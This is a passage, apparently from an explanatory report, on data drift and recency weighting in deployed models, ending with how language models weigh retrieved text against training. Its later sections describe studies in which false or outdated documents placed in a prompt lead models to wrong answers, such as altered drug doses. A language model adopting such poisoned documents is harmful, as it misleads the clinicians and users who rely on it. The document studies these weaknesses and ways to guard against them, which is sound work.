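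The patients were about as ill as before, and their overall death rate was similar. But they had fewer blood tests, and a quarter of appointments took place by phone or video. The share of appointments with no recent laboratory results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the model gave these an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others. As with the unmeasured blood urea in the pneumonia data, the model had learned that patients without tests were usually healthy, whereas in the pandemic some patients had no tests because they were staying at home.

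A hospital that monitored the AUROC might not have noticed the drift. The final version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that overall discrimination did not markedly decline. The ranking of patients by risk stayed largely the same, but fewer patients crossed the fixed 10% line. Similarly, in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, the AUROC of some models that predicted deaths after surgery hardly changed, while the trade-off between sensitivity and the share of flags that were correct worsened drastically. Outcome-based monitoring at Penn would also have lagged by six months, the time it takes to learn whether a prediction was right. A monthly count of patients without blood tests would have revealed the change much sooner, although someone would still have had to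 work out that it mattered.

Changes in record-keeping can also make a model less accurate, even if the patients stay the same. Journalists at STAT and researchers at MIT built an experimental sepsis model from intensive-care records of 2008 to 2010 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its AUROC fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 by the end of 2015, the year the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes. In *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, Halamka and Cerrato attribute the decline to the new codes, some of which affected how the records showed the risk of sepsis. They also mention that the first signs of trouble came a few years after training, so part of the decline may have preceded the switch. A test on the model's inputs would detect new codes on the first day, and the hospital would probably know the date of the switch in advance.

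The largest study of drift, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined a US Veterans Health Administration model that scores more than five million patients for their risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. Among patients in the top tenth of scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, and false positives rose by 18,288. Kolla and colleagues found 19 features whose distribution had changed markedly, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift.

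Judging by the paper's own figures, precision fell mainly because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, while the model's sensitivity stayed at about 48%. If a model always flags a tenth of patients and catches the same share of a rarer outcome, fewer of its flags will be correct. This effect alone would lower precision from 18.3% to about 14.4%, which is nearly all of the fall. Staff did waste more effort on false positives, but the model had hardly become worse at distinguishing patients who would have the outcome from those who wouldn't. An alarm based on precision would have sent engineers looking for a fault in the model.

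Monitoring in other hospitals has found both harmful and harmless shifts. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the use of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, with records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector applies a two-sample test to the model's predictions over a moving 14-day window, so it needs no outcome data. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and when the researchers checked the outcomes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease had dropped by 0.12. It did not flag an upgrade to a third test, for heart damage. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but the moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first lockdown.

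A tool that predicts blood culture results maintained its performance during the later pandemic. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports a year of control charts, which plot performance against limits for normal variation. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the tool's training data, and treatment rules changed almost monthly. The tool's AUROC still averaged 0.78, in line with earlier tests, and no measure crossed its limits. A detector that monitored only the inputs could easily have raised an alarm despite this stable performance.

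The British X-ray trial, a simulation with past images, shows that routine monitoring still needs much work. Luis and colleagues kept a CUSUM chart for each finding that two commercial AI products could report, such as a mass in the chest, and compared the product's answers with the rate expected for patients of that age and sex. They set the limits by simulating 5,000 runs without drift, so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Four charts crossed a limit. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts, and chance alone would produce about one false alarm for every 20 charts.

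These results come from only one of the two trusts, because the software deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the other trust's data were gone before the team came to collect them. When outcomes take six months to arrive, a hospital that keeps its monitoring data for only 30 days cannot check an alarm against what happened to the patients. Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions do not routinely monitor their products' performance. At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

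## How much weight recent data should get

Once the invented city knows its data have drifted, it has to decide how much of the old data to keep. If it keeps too little, its rankings will follow chance events, an error called recency over-weighting. Keeping too much causes slow adaptation, in which old data still influence the rankings after the world has changed, as when scooter batteries began to cause fires.

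*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* used a simulation on real records to measure how much predictions worsen when a model adapts slowly. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, was 0.113 when the researchers retrained the model every week and 0.123 when they never did (lower is better). When conditions change very fast, even a few months of data can be too much. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* describes models that learned only from the previous 21 days of data during the 2020 outbreak.

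### Noise against drift

Suppose inspectors rate the stairwells in one district every month, and the true average rating changes by Δ points a month. They see only a few buildings, so each month's average also contains a random error with variance σ². The city estimates the current rating by averaging the last k months. This reduces the variance of the random error to σ²/k, but the ratings are now (k − 1)/2 months old on average, so the estimate lags behind the truth by Δ(k − 1)/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

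error = σ²/k + Δ²(k − 1)²/4

With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Months averaged (k) | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 1.52 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives k²(k − 1) = 2(σ/Δ)². The best k therefore grows roughly as (σ/Δ)^(2/3), and here it is about 10. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be only about four times as long. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) derives the same two-thirds power for a mean that may move in either direction by at most Δ in each period.

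### What a forgetting factor does

Many systems reduce the weight of old data gradually instead of cutting them off. They multiply the weight by a forgetting factor λ for each period of age, so data that are a periods old get a weight of λᵃ. With a long history, dividing by the total gives weights of (1 − λ)λᵃ. Their mean age is

λ / (1 − λ)

and the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is

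(1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.9, the mean age of the weighted data is 9 periods and the effective sample size is 19. A plain average of the last 19 periods also has a mean age of 9, so the two methods have exactly the same error under steady drift. The length of the memory therefore matters more than the shape of the weights. In the stairwell example, λ = 0.81 does as well as the ten-month window.

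Suppose the city's software applies a factor of 0.9 every week. A fire from a year ago would then count for 0.4% as much as one from this week. Five years of records contain about 600 fires, but the estimates would be only as precise as if they came from 19 equally weighted weeks, or about 44 fires in the city and nine in each district. For a district with a true rate of 24 fires a year, the estimate would have a standard error of about 8, so equally dangerous districts would keep changing places in the ranking. The unlucky week with three fires would raise its district's estimate from 24 to about 37.

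When the estimate is a simple average, software can apply these weights without storing any old data. The update is

new estimate = (1 − β) × old estimate + β × newest value

A constant β of 1 − λ gives exponential forgetting, while setting β to 1/t at period t gives every period equal weight. Ul Abrar, Michelusi and Larsson (2026), in *Distributed Optimization with Streaming Data*, use the same rule to weight the cases in a model's training objective, though their training steps still require the old cases. They point out that starting with a high β and shrinking it towards 1/t allows fast learning at first and stability later. With a constant β, more history eventually stops helping. Even without drift, a century of data with λ = 0.9 would have an effective sample size of 19.

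A system can also end up favouring recent data as a side effect of another choice. *Sliding Window Training* (2024) describes a recommender that could process only 100 items at a time, to keep its responses fast. Its usual training procedure therefore used only the latest 100 items from each user's history, which covers two days for someone who clicks on 50 items a day.

### Are the newest data most like tomorrow?

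The newest data are often the most like future data, which is the usual argument for giving them the most weight. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 language models on 12 sets of dated questions and tasks. Predicting each model's accuracy from its latest yearly score gave errors about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all earlier years. With monthly scores, the errors were about a fifth smaller. But the latest monthly score, though the most relevant, was also noisy, and methods that drew on several months, including simple exponential smoothing, did better than the latest month alone.

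*Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Approaches for Session-based Recommendation in E-Commerce* (2020) reports a similar result for online shops. Most models did best when trained on the newest few days of browsing, but an equal mix of the newest and oldest days was nearly as good.

However, a temporary shock can make the newest data the least useful. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on flight-delay records from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested them on records from 2024. One was a foundation model, which uses past cases as examples when it makes a prediction. Beyond a certain point, giving it more of the 2020 records made its predictions for 2024 worse.

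Seasons cause a similar problem. When Rubachev and colleagues trained on only the latest tenth of a weather dataset, the training cases all came from late spring and the test cases came from July. More spring cases could not have made up for the lack of summer data. In the city, a model refitted every September to the previous three months would have almost no data about heaters. Revolut, a financial technology company, chose 25 months of history for the banking model it describes in *PRAGMA* (2026) to balance variety against relevance and computing cost. That period also includes every season twice.

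Old conditions can also return at irregular intervals. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026) call this recurrent drift in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*. If a freezing winter comes about once in five years, the last one is a better guide to the next than any of the mild winters since. A single year can also be unusually informative for less obvious reasons. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong hospitals, trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on 2018. The 2013 model predicted deaths best, with an AUROC of 0.881, although the 2017 model was very close at 0.878.

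Short windows also leave out rare events, such as water supply contamination, one of Li and colleagues' examples. If a serious tower fire happens once every four years on average, a 12-month window contains none about 78% of the time. A model fitted to that window may well rate towers as safe.

Finally, the newest outcomes may be incomplete. Suppose the city's target is whether a building burns within a year of being scored, and 12% do. Of the buildings scored a month ago, only about 1% have burned so far, and careless software will record all the others as safe. If the software gives equal weight to five years of monthly scores, it will put the average risk at 10.9%. With a monthly forgetting factor of 0.9, it will put the risk at 7.2%, because most of the weight falls on buildings whose year isn't over. The city can wait until each building's year is complete, but then its newest usable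 data are a year old. It can also count only the months for which it has observed each building, or choose a target that it learns sooner, such as hazards found at inspection. (Recent outcomes may also reflect the system's own advice, which makes them a poor guide to what would happen without it.)

The best choice of past data can depend on how far ahead the system has to predict. *Which Past Matters?* (Chalvatzis, 2026) used one type of model to forecast the returns of up to 1,000 US shares and varied which months it learned from. A six-month selection that favoured recent months worked best for forecasts 5 to 15 minutes ahead, while selections that treated all months alike worked best for forecasts one or two hours ahead. These results are weak evidence for any general rule, since the best five-minute forecasts had a rank correlation of only 0.019 with the outcome and the models' performance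 varied greatly from one half-year to the next. But they do count against using one forgetting factor for every task.

### When old data cost less than they seem to

Theorists often measure the harm from using old data by the discrepancy, the largest difference between past and present error for any rule the model could have learned. Brock and Nagler (2026) show in *Beyond Discrepancy* that this measure can greatly overstate the harm, which depends on whether the best rule has changed.

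Suppose the city's older hazard ratings are noisier because inspectors used to rush, but missing sprinklers and frayed wiring add as much to the danger now as they did then. The best rule is the same as before, so the old ratings introduce no bias. The discrepancy is still large because every rule has a larger error on the old ratings, and this could be mistaken for a reason to discard them. The best rule also stays the same if the city used to have more warehouses, provided that the model includes the right features and their true relation to danger is linear and has not changed. If the model leaves out something important, a different mix of buildings can change the best rule.

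The discrepancy also overstates the error from slow, steady drift. Bounds based on it add the lag itself to the error, but the error from drift actually grows with the square of the lag, as in the stairwell formula. For small lags the square is much smaller, so using these bounds to choose the memory makes it too short. If the best weight in a one-feature model drifts by 0.001 a period, the discrepancy gives a memory of about 32 periods and the squared lag gives about 100, leaving out constants. The difference disappears when drift is fast. Brock and Nagler do not say how to choose the weights from data, and they leave sudden breaks to later work.

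There is some evidence that old data can help even after a sudden break. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* used hospital records in which a model's performance dropped from October 2015. Training on later records together with reweighted earlier ones gave an AUROC about 17% higher than training on the later records alone. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, instead trained one model on old data and another on new data to predict acute kidney injury, then used a third model to combine their predictions.

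### Choosing the weights from the data

The formula for the best window requires the rate of drift, which the city doesn't know. Han and colleagues' adaptive window works without it:

1. For each window length, the software computes the average and a noise allowance, which is a limit on how far chance is likely to have moved that average.
2. It compares the window's average with the average of every shorter window. If a gap is larger than the two noise allowances combined, the excess is evidence of drift. The largest excess is the window's estimated bias.
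3. It chooses the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise allowance.

Suppose the average stairwell rating is 6.0 over the last 3 months, 5.5 over 12 months and 3.5 over 48 months, with noise allowances of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Each window's total is its estimated bias plus its noise allowance. The 3-month window's total is 1.2. The 12-month average differs from the 3-month average by less than their combined allowances, so the 12-month window has no estimated bias and its total is 0.6. The 48-month average differs from the 12-month average by 2.0, which is 1.1 more than their combined allowances, so the 48-month window's total is 1.4. The software chooses the 12-month window because it has the lowest total.

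Han and colleagues prove that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, this method does as well as the best window chosen by someone who knows the drift. They then used it to select between prediction models on two datasets. In one, the models estimated the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, with data grouped by week. In the other, they predicted flat prices in Dubai, with data grouped by month.

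| Periods used to select the model | Error for papers (× 1,000) | Error for flat prices |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

Using only the latest period was nearly the best way to select a model of flat prices, but by far the worst for the papers. The adaptive window came close to the best choice for the flats and avoided the worst for both. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The adaptive window always runs back from the present without a gap, so it cannot skip over a pandemic or include last winter without also including the summer. Han and colleagues leave seasons to future research.

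Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, estimate a separate weight for each past period. They treat the remaining drift, after allowing for trends and seasons, as the sum of many small random changes. The best weights then minimise the expected mismatch between the weighted past and the next period, plus a penalty for relying on too few cases. In its simpler form, their method gives the kth most recent of K periods the weight

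α₁ × (1/K) + α₂ × (1 if k = 1, otherwise 0) + α₃ × θᵏ⁻¹ / (1 + θ + … + θᴷ⁻¹)

where the three α values add up to 1. The terms stand for an equal average of the whole history, extra weight for the latest period, and exponential forgetting. The builders choose the α values and θ by testing them on past data.

The researchers applied this to a model that predicts gender from American school yearbook photographs, training it on pictures from before 1970 and testing it on later ones. Refitting the last layer with the estimated weights improved accuracy for 10 of 11 training methods (from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary training), though some of the gain may have come from the refitting itself. They also forecast the volatility of 15 stock indices with a more flexible version, in which they capped the weight of the newest week. This version beat equal weights and a ten-week window but did no better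 than well-tuned exponential weights, so a simple forgetting factor may be good enough if somebody tests it properly.

Shrinkage, which pulls a recent estimate towards the long-run one, is a simpler safeguard. Let v be the noise variance of the recent estimate and τ² the typical squared difference between the current rate and the long-run rate. If the long-run rate is itself well measured, the best weight for the recent estimate is

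B = τ² / (τ² + v)

and the long-run estimate gets the rest. Suppose a district's fire rate typically differs from its long-run average of 24 a year by about 5, so τ² is 25. If fires occur independently, a rate based on one week has a variance of 24 × 52, or 1,248, and B is only 2%. The week with three fires therefore raises the district's estimate from 24 to about 27, not to 156. The recent estimate earns more weight as evidence accumulates, with a B of 21% after three months and 51% after a year.

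### Learning new patterns without forgetting old ones

A large model can be expensive to retrain on its whole history, so builders often fine-tune it, continuing its training on new data alone. This is an extreme form of recency weighting. Yoo, Kang and Tong (2025), in *Continual Recommender Systems*, warn that fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites patterns the model learned earlier. Researchers call the tension between retaining old patterns (stability) and learning new ones (plasticity) the stability-plasticity trade-off.

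Replay protects stability by mixing some stored old cases into each update. Builders can't replay every old case, so they have to choose which to keep. Yoo and colleagues describe methods that choose cases that are common, that earlier models got wrong, or that have a large influence on training. A fire department should probably also keep the records of its few tower fires and a sample of cases from each season. If it replays rare cases more often than they occur, it must reduce their weight or correct the scores afterwards, or the model will overestimate their risk.

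Another safeguard is to limit how far each update can move the model. The builders add a penalty for moving a weight w away from its old value:

minimise (loss on new data) + μ × (w − w_old)²

Suppose missing sprinklers add two points to a building's score, and the latest month's data alone would raise this to six. If the loss on the new data is (w − 6)² and the penalty for changing the weight is μ(w − 2)², with μ set to 3, the update stops at three points. If the latest month was a fluke, the penalty has prevented most of an unwarranted change. If the change is real and every later month supports it, the weight takes eight updates to cover 90% of the distance to six. In this simple case the penalty is equivalent to a forgetting factor of μ/(1 + μ), or 0.75, so a builder who also discounts old cases is adjusting the speed of adaptation twice. Some recommenders adjust the limit for each user,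 allowing larger changes for people whose tastes are shifting.

Builders can check whether an update has made the model forget something important, which neither safeguard detects, by testing it on past episodes that may return. *Drift Happens* (2026) arranges such tests in a temporal drift matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the performance on data from period j of a model trained on data up to period i. The matrix shows how much performance on earlier periods is lost through retraining and how well each model performs on periods after its training data ends.

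For example, the city's newly retrained model might catch 45% of last summer's fires, up from 40% with the old model, but only 20% of the fires in the last freezing winter, down from 35%. A test on recent data alone would favour the new model. The city must keep the test cases out of training and replay. It should also choose episodes that could plausibly recur, because even a perfect score on a winter when every building had coal stoves would be of little use.

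It also matters which cases developers use to choose between versions of a model, and Rubachev and colleagues found that this matters more as training data grow. When they tuned neural networks on a random sample from the training period, adding training data sometimes improved results for that period but worsened them for later periods. Tuning on cases from a later period, closer to the conditions of use, generally prevented this.

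Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose scoring the two qualities separately. They split a dataset into an earlier and a later half, and relabel a random half of the later items as new ones to create a sudden change. They train one model on the earlier data and another on both halves. If S with subscripts i and j is the performance of model i on held-out cases from half j, then

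stability = 1 − (S₁₁ − S₂₁)

plasticity = S₂₂ − S₁₂

Stability falls below 1 if retraining makes the model worse on old cases, and plasticity is the improvement on new cases. The researchers tried this on book ratings from 1,488 Goodreads users. They counted how often the model's top 20 suggestions included a held-out book the user had liked.

| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (suggests what similar readers liked) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
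| Matrix factorisation (summarises readers and books as short lists of numbers) | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| Neural network | 1.008 | 0.276 |

The three algorithms ranked in opposite orders on stability and plasticity, as expected from the trade-off. But these are only three algorithms on one dataset, and two of them became better at predicting old choices after retraining. Lavoura and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias here, because the second model has seen the same readers' later choices. They are also reviewing whether relabelling half the items creates a large enough change.

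### A live test at YouTube Music

Offline tests cannot show how people will respond to a change in the weights. In *Breaking the Loop* (2026), Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues report a live experiment on the homepage of YouTube Music, where a model ranks songs, albums and playlists. The company trains the model continuously on the previous 28 days of users' behaviour. The researchers wanted the homepage to promote new releases, defined as music less than seven days old. These appear only in the last few days of the training data, so the researchers expected that giving recent days exponentially more weight would help the model learn about them.

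They compared users with and without the change for two weeks, with millions of daily visitors in each group.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with music released in the last day | −3.33% | −6.94% to 0.28% |
| Engagement with music released in the last 7 days | −0.87% | −2.69% to 0.95% |
| Engagement with music new to the listener | +0.91% | 0.35% to 1.46% |
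| Diversity of artists | −0.27% | −0.44% to −0.10% |
| Overall homepage engagement | +0.07% | −0.17% to 0.32% |

The change did not measurably help new releases, and the estimated effects on them were slightly negative. Listeners engaged more with music they had not played before, but the range of artists narrowed a little.

One likely reason is that the researchers used the age of the data as a stand-in for the age of the music. If the weights fell by 10% a day, the last seven days would have 55% of the total weight instead of 25%. But established songs presumably account for most of the listening in those days too, so they would gain weight along with the new releases.

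Extending the model to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, and promoting the items with the most uncertain predictions, raised engagement with day-old releases by 7.75% but reduced the diversity of artists by 0.95%. How much of the gain came from the promotion is unclear, because adding the uncertainty estimates without using them in the ranking raised engagement by 5.32%, which the researchers cannot fully explain. The experiment tested one form of recency weighting on one homepage for two weeks. Other forms might work better, and the test was too short to show slower effects on what people listen to.

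## How language models weigh recent text against what they learned in training

Builders who use a window or a forgetting factor decide how much old data count, but nobody makes that decision for a large language model. Its developers train it on text up to a cut-off date, and newer facts reach it only through the prompt, where a user pastes them in or a search tool adds them (retrieval-augmented generation). How much the model relies on the prompt rather than on what it learned in training is a by-product of that training, and the wording of the prompt can change it.

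Suppose the invented city's fire department uses a language model to answer inspectors' questions about the fire code. The model might give more weight to one passage than another because it has a newer date or because of its position in the prompt. It might also give more weight to the prompt than to what it learned in training, even if the passage in the prompt comes from an old edition of the code. These effects are easy to confuse, since the last message in a chat is also the newest. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also lists conflicts within what a model learned in training. A model trained on both editions of the code may give either answer, depending on how the inspector words the question.

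### What a model learned, and from when

A model can give outdated advice about a change that happened well before its training cut-off, so the cut-off date can make it seem more current than it is. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 721 multiple-choice questions drawn from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two that are simply wrong, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. The figures for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, were 54% and 27%. Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cut-off, probably because a new guideline appears in far less training text than one that has been cited for ten years.

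The models did even worse when asked what an older guideline had recommended, with accuracy at 25% to 54% of its level for current guidelines. Doctors sometimes need the older version, for example to judge whether a past treatment was reasonable at the time.

Courts need old law to decide cases about events that happened before the law changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes in which the answer depends on the date. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a landlord's notice. The objection is valid because the law has not required a signed letter since January 2025. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful then, but a rule that took effect in August 2017 would allow it.

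The table gives the share of questions on which a model reached the right outcome. For the last column, software first removed every version of the law not in force on the date in the question, then retrieved the remaining passages most similar to the question.

| Model and type of question | No retrieval | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law amended after the cut-off | 24% | 63% | 87% |
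| ChatGPT-5.1, law amended after the cut-off | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law | 50% | 47% | 73% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can get some right by guessing. Without retrieval, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases but never gave fully correct reasoning. With the date filter, its reasoning was fully correct in about half of cases.

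Web search helped less, and ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on older law. Answers that used web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on a 0-to-1 scale for cases after October 2014 than for earlier ones, while the other methods showed no significant gap. Search engines probably return the current text of a statute whatever date the question concerns, so the gap is better evidence of a recency bias in the search than in the models.

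### Newer dates and later positions

A better test of the models themselves is to change only the date on a passage. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*. For each of 129 search queries, a model ranked 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then added an invented publication date to every passage, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the lowest-ranked, and had the model rank them again.

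Every model's top ten shifted toward newer passages, by an average of between 0.82 years (Qwen2.5-72B on one set of queries) and 4.78 years (LLaMA3-8B on the other). Sorting purely by date would have produced a shift of 90 years, so even LLaMA3-8B's shift was only about 5% of that. But some passages moved far in the ranking, one of them by 95 places.

These figures probably overstate the preference for newer dates. The best passages had the oldest dates, so even a random reshuffling would have made the top ten newer and the bottom ten older. The second ranking also started from a different order than the first, which can change the result. Ranking the passages again with the same date on all of them would show how much of the shift is unrelated to the dates.

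Fang and colleagues also gave four of the models pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. They added a 1980 date to the passage the model had preferred and a 2025 date to the other, without changing their order. The model's choice reversed in 8.9% of pairs for Qwen2.5-72B and 25.2% for LLaMA3-8B. Some of the reversed pairs may have been near-ties, where any added text would have changed the choice.

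Language models sometimes favour older material. When they choose which scientific papers to cite, they tend to pick older ones than human authors do. According to *Citing Less Critically* (2026), the gap is largest for citations that contrast a paper with earlier work, at 1.6 to 3.1 years for the four models with a significant difference. The models were presumably drawing on their training, in which older papers appear more often.

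New information can also get too little weight because of its position. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) describes chat models that keep relying on a user's early statements, such as "I love spicy food", after the user has mentioned a stomach ache. A model divides its attention among all the text in the prompt, and the shares add up to 1. If it attended to every message equally, the latest correction would get a tenth of its attention in a chat of 10 messages and a hundredth in a chat of 100.

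Liao's remedy combines a change in training with a penalty that lowers the attention score of each earlier turn by

0.5 × (age in turns) / 8

so a message from eight turns ago keeps e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the weight it would otherwise have had, before the shares are rescaled. This amounts to a forgetting factor of about 0.94 per turn. The developers' standing instructions at the start of the prompt are exempt. An obvious risk is that an allergy mentioned early in a consultation will fade as well, although Liao reports that the model's recall of older facts held up in stress tests.

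### When the prompt contradicts the training

Early experiments suggested that models ignore text that contradicts their training. Researchers had created the contradictions by swapping a name, which could make a passage incoherent. In one, London was the capital of the United States and home to the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had a language model write coherent false passages instead. Models readily changed their answers to match these passages when the prompt contained no other evidence. When the prompt also included a passage that supported what the models had learned in training, they tended to keep their original answer.

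Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both kinds of error in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses. They altered the answer in a genuine document by varying amounts and compared each model's answers with and without the document. Models were most likely to adopt a false answer when it was plausible. In one example, the correct maximum dose was 30 mg a day, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It adopted the false figure when the document said 45 mg but rejected it when the document said 300 mg. Models were also more likely to adopt the document's answer when their confidence in their own was low.

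An outdated document, unlike a false one, was once correct and may still look authoritative. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) used 317 reversals of official advice in medicine, law, software and online platform policies to measure how often a model that had answered correctly by itself went wrong after reading the old advice. With a neutral prompt, this happened in 30% of medical cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. Telling the models to follow the document where it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%.

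GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The prompt apparently included that instruction, so the result partly measures how readily the model follows instructions. In the other three fields, it lost only 16 of its 79 correct answers.

The table compares these results with those in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 models on common-sense and arithmetic questions.

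| Test | Correct answer lost to a wrong document | Wrong answer not corrected by a right document |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, six models, false documents | 42% to 79% | 10% to 21% |
| Li and colleagues, 27 models, false statements | 69% on average | 10% on average |
| Ahmed and colleagues, small models, outdated medical advice, neutral prompt | 30% to 37% | Not measured |
| Ahmed and colleagues, open models told to follow the document, medical advice | 66% to 91% | 0% to 3% |
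| Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-5.5, outdated medical advice | 89% | Not measured |

The tests differ too much to show a trend, but the 2026 results give no sign that models have become better at resisting bad documents. Greater knowledge did not protect GPT-5.5, which answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without a document. All these models have successors, which may do better.

Keeping a wrong answer despite a correct document is rarer in these tests. Wu and colleagues' models did so in just 4% to 7% of cases where only the document was right, and their other errors matched neither the document nor their own original answer. This error may be more common for facts that change over time, which matter most here. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least effective at changing models' answers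 about such facts. Ahmed and colleagues got their high correction rates with prompts that told the models to follow the document. A builder who removes that instruction to guard against old documents may lose some of those corrections.

### A preliminary report against an established guideline

In a hypothetical case, a national heart society's 2022 guideline recommends a drug after a heart attack. In November 2026, a research team posts a preliminary report of one trial in which patients on the drug did worse. A doctor asks a language model whether to prescribe it. If the search tool favours recent text and returns only the report, the model has one coherent, recent document in its prompt and may well follow the report instead of the guideline it learned in training.

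A well-designed system should give the guideline's recommendation as the current standard, then describe the report separately and explain how the two differ. To do this, it needs information on each document's date, its type (a society's guideline or an unreviewed report), the patients it covers, and whether the new document supersedes the old one. However recent a research team's data, only the society or a regulator with authority over the drug can replace the recommendation.

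A guideline that is still in force may nevertheless be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues' examples of reversed advice include the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump well. Suppose that nine in ten such recommendations are sound, and that a preliminary trial contradicts 10% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. The chance that this recommendation is sound is then

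(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 60%

down from 90%. The doctor should hear about the report, and might reasonably choose an equally good alternative drug if there is one. If there isn't, one preliminary trial is a weak reason to withhold the treatment. An intelligence officer has a similar problem when a single field report contradicts an established assessment, with the added danger that an enemy planted the report.

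### Tests and safeguards

A builder can measure the effects of date and position together by giving the model pairs of equally relevant passages, A and B. Each pair goes through four runs, which cover both ways of assigning the newer date and both orders:

date effect = share of runs in which the model picks the newer passage − 50%

position effect = share of runs in which the model picks the first passage − 50%

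A model that always picks passage A for its content scores zero for both date and order, because A has the newer date in half the runs and comes first in half. If 100 pairs give 400 runs, and the model picks the newer passage in 232 and the first one in 220, the date effect is 8 percentage points and the order effect is 5. The test takes 400 short queries for each new version of the model and none during daily use.

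If the date has no bearing on the question, the software can hide it while the model ranks the passages. This removes the influence of the label, though the text may still reveal its age. If the date does matter, the software should filter by it, as Prior and colleagues did, instead of relying on the model to consider it. When they removed the filter in a test on some of their questions, accuracy dropped substantially. The main difficulty is that the filter needs an archive of every version of the law with its dates. Germany has no official machine-readable archive, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website.

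Models use dates much better when the prompt also states when old advice stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old recommendation twice, dating the question once before the recommendation lapsed and once after. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B correctly switched to the new answer in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. Smaller models improved much less.

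Such information helps only if it is complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. With a correct record of replacements, the models caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

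| Model | Both documents, no record | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning about gaps |
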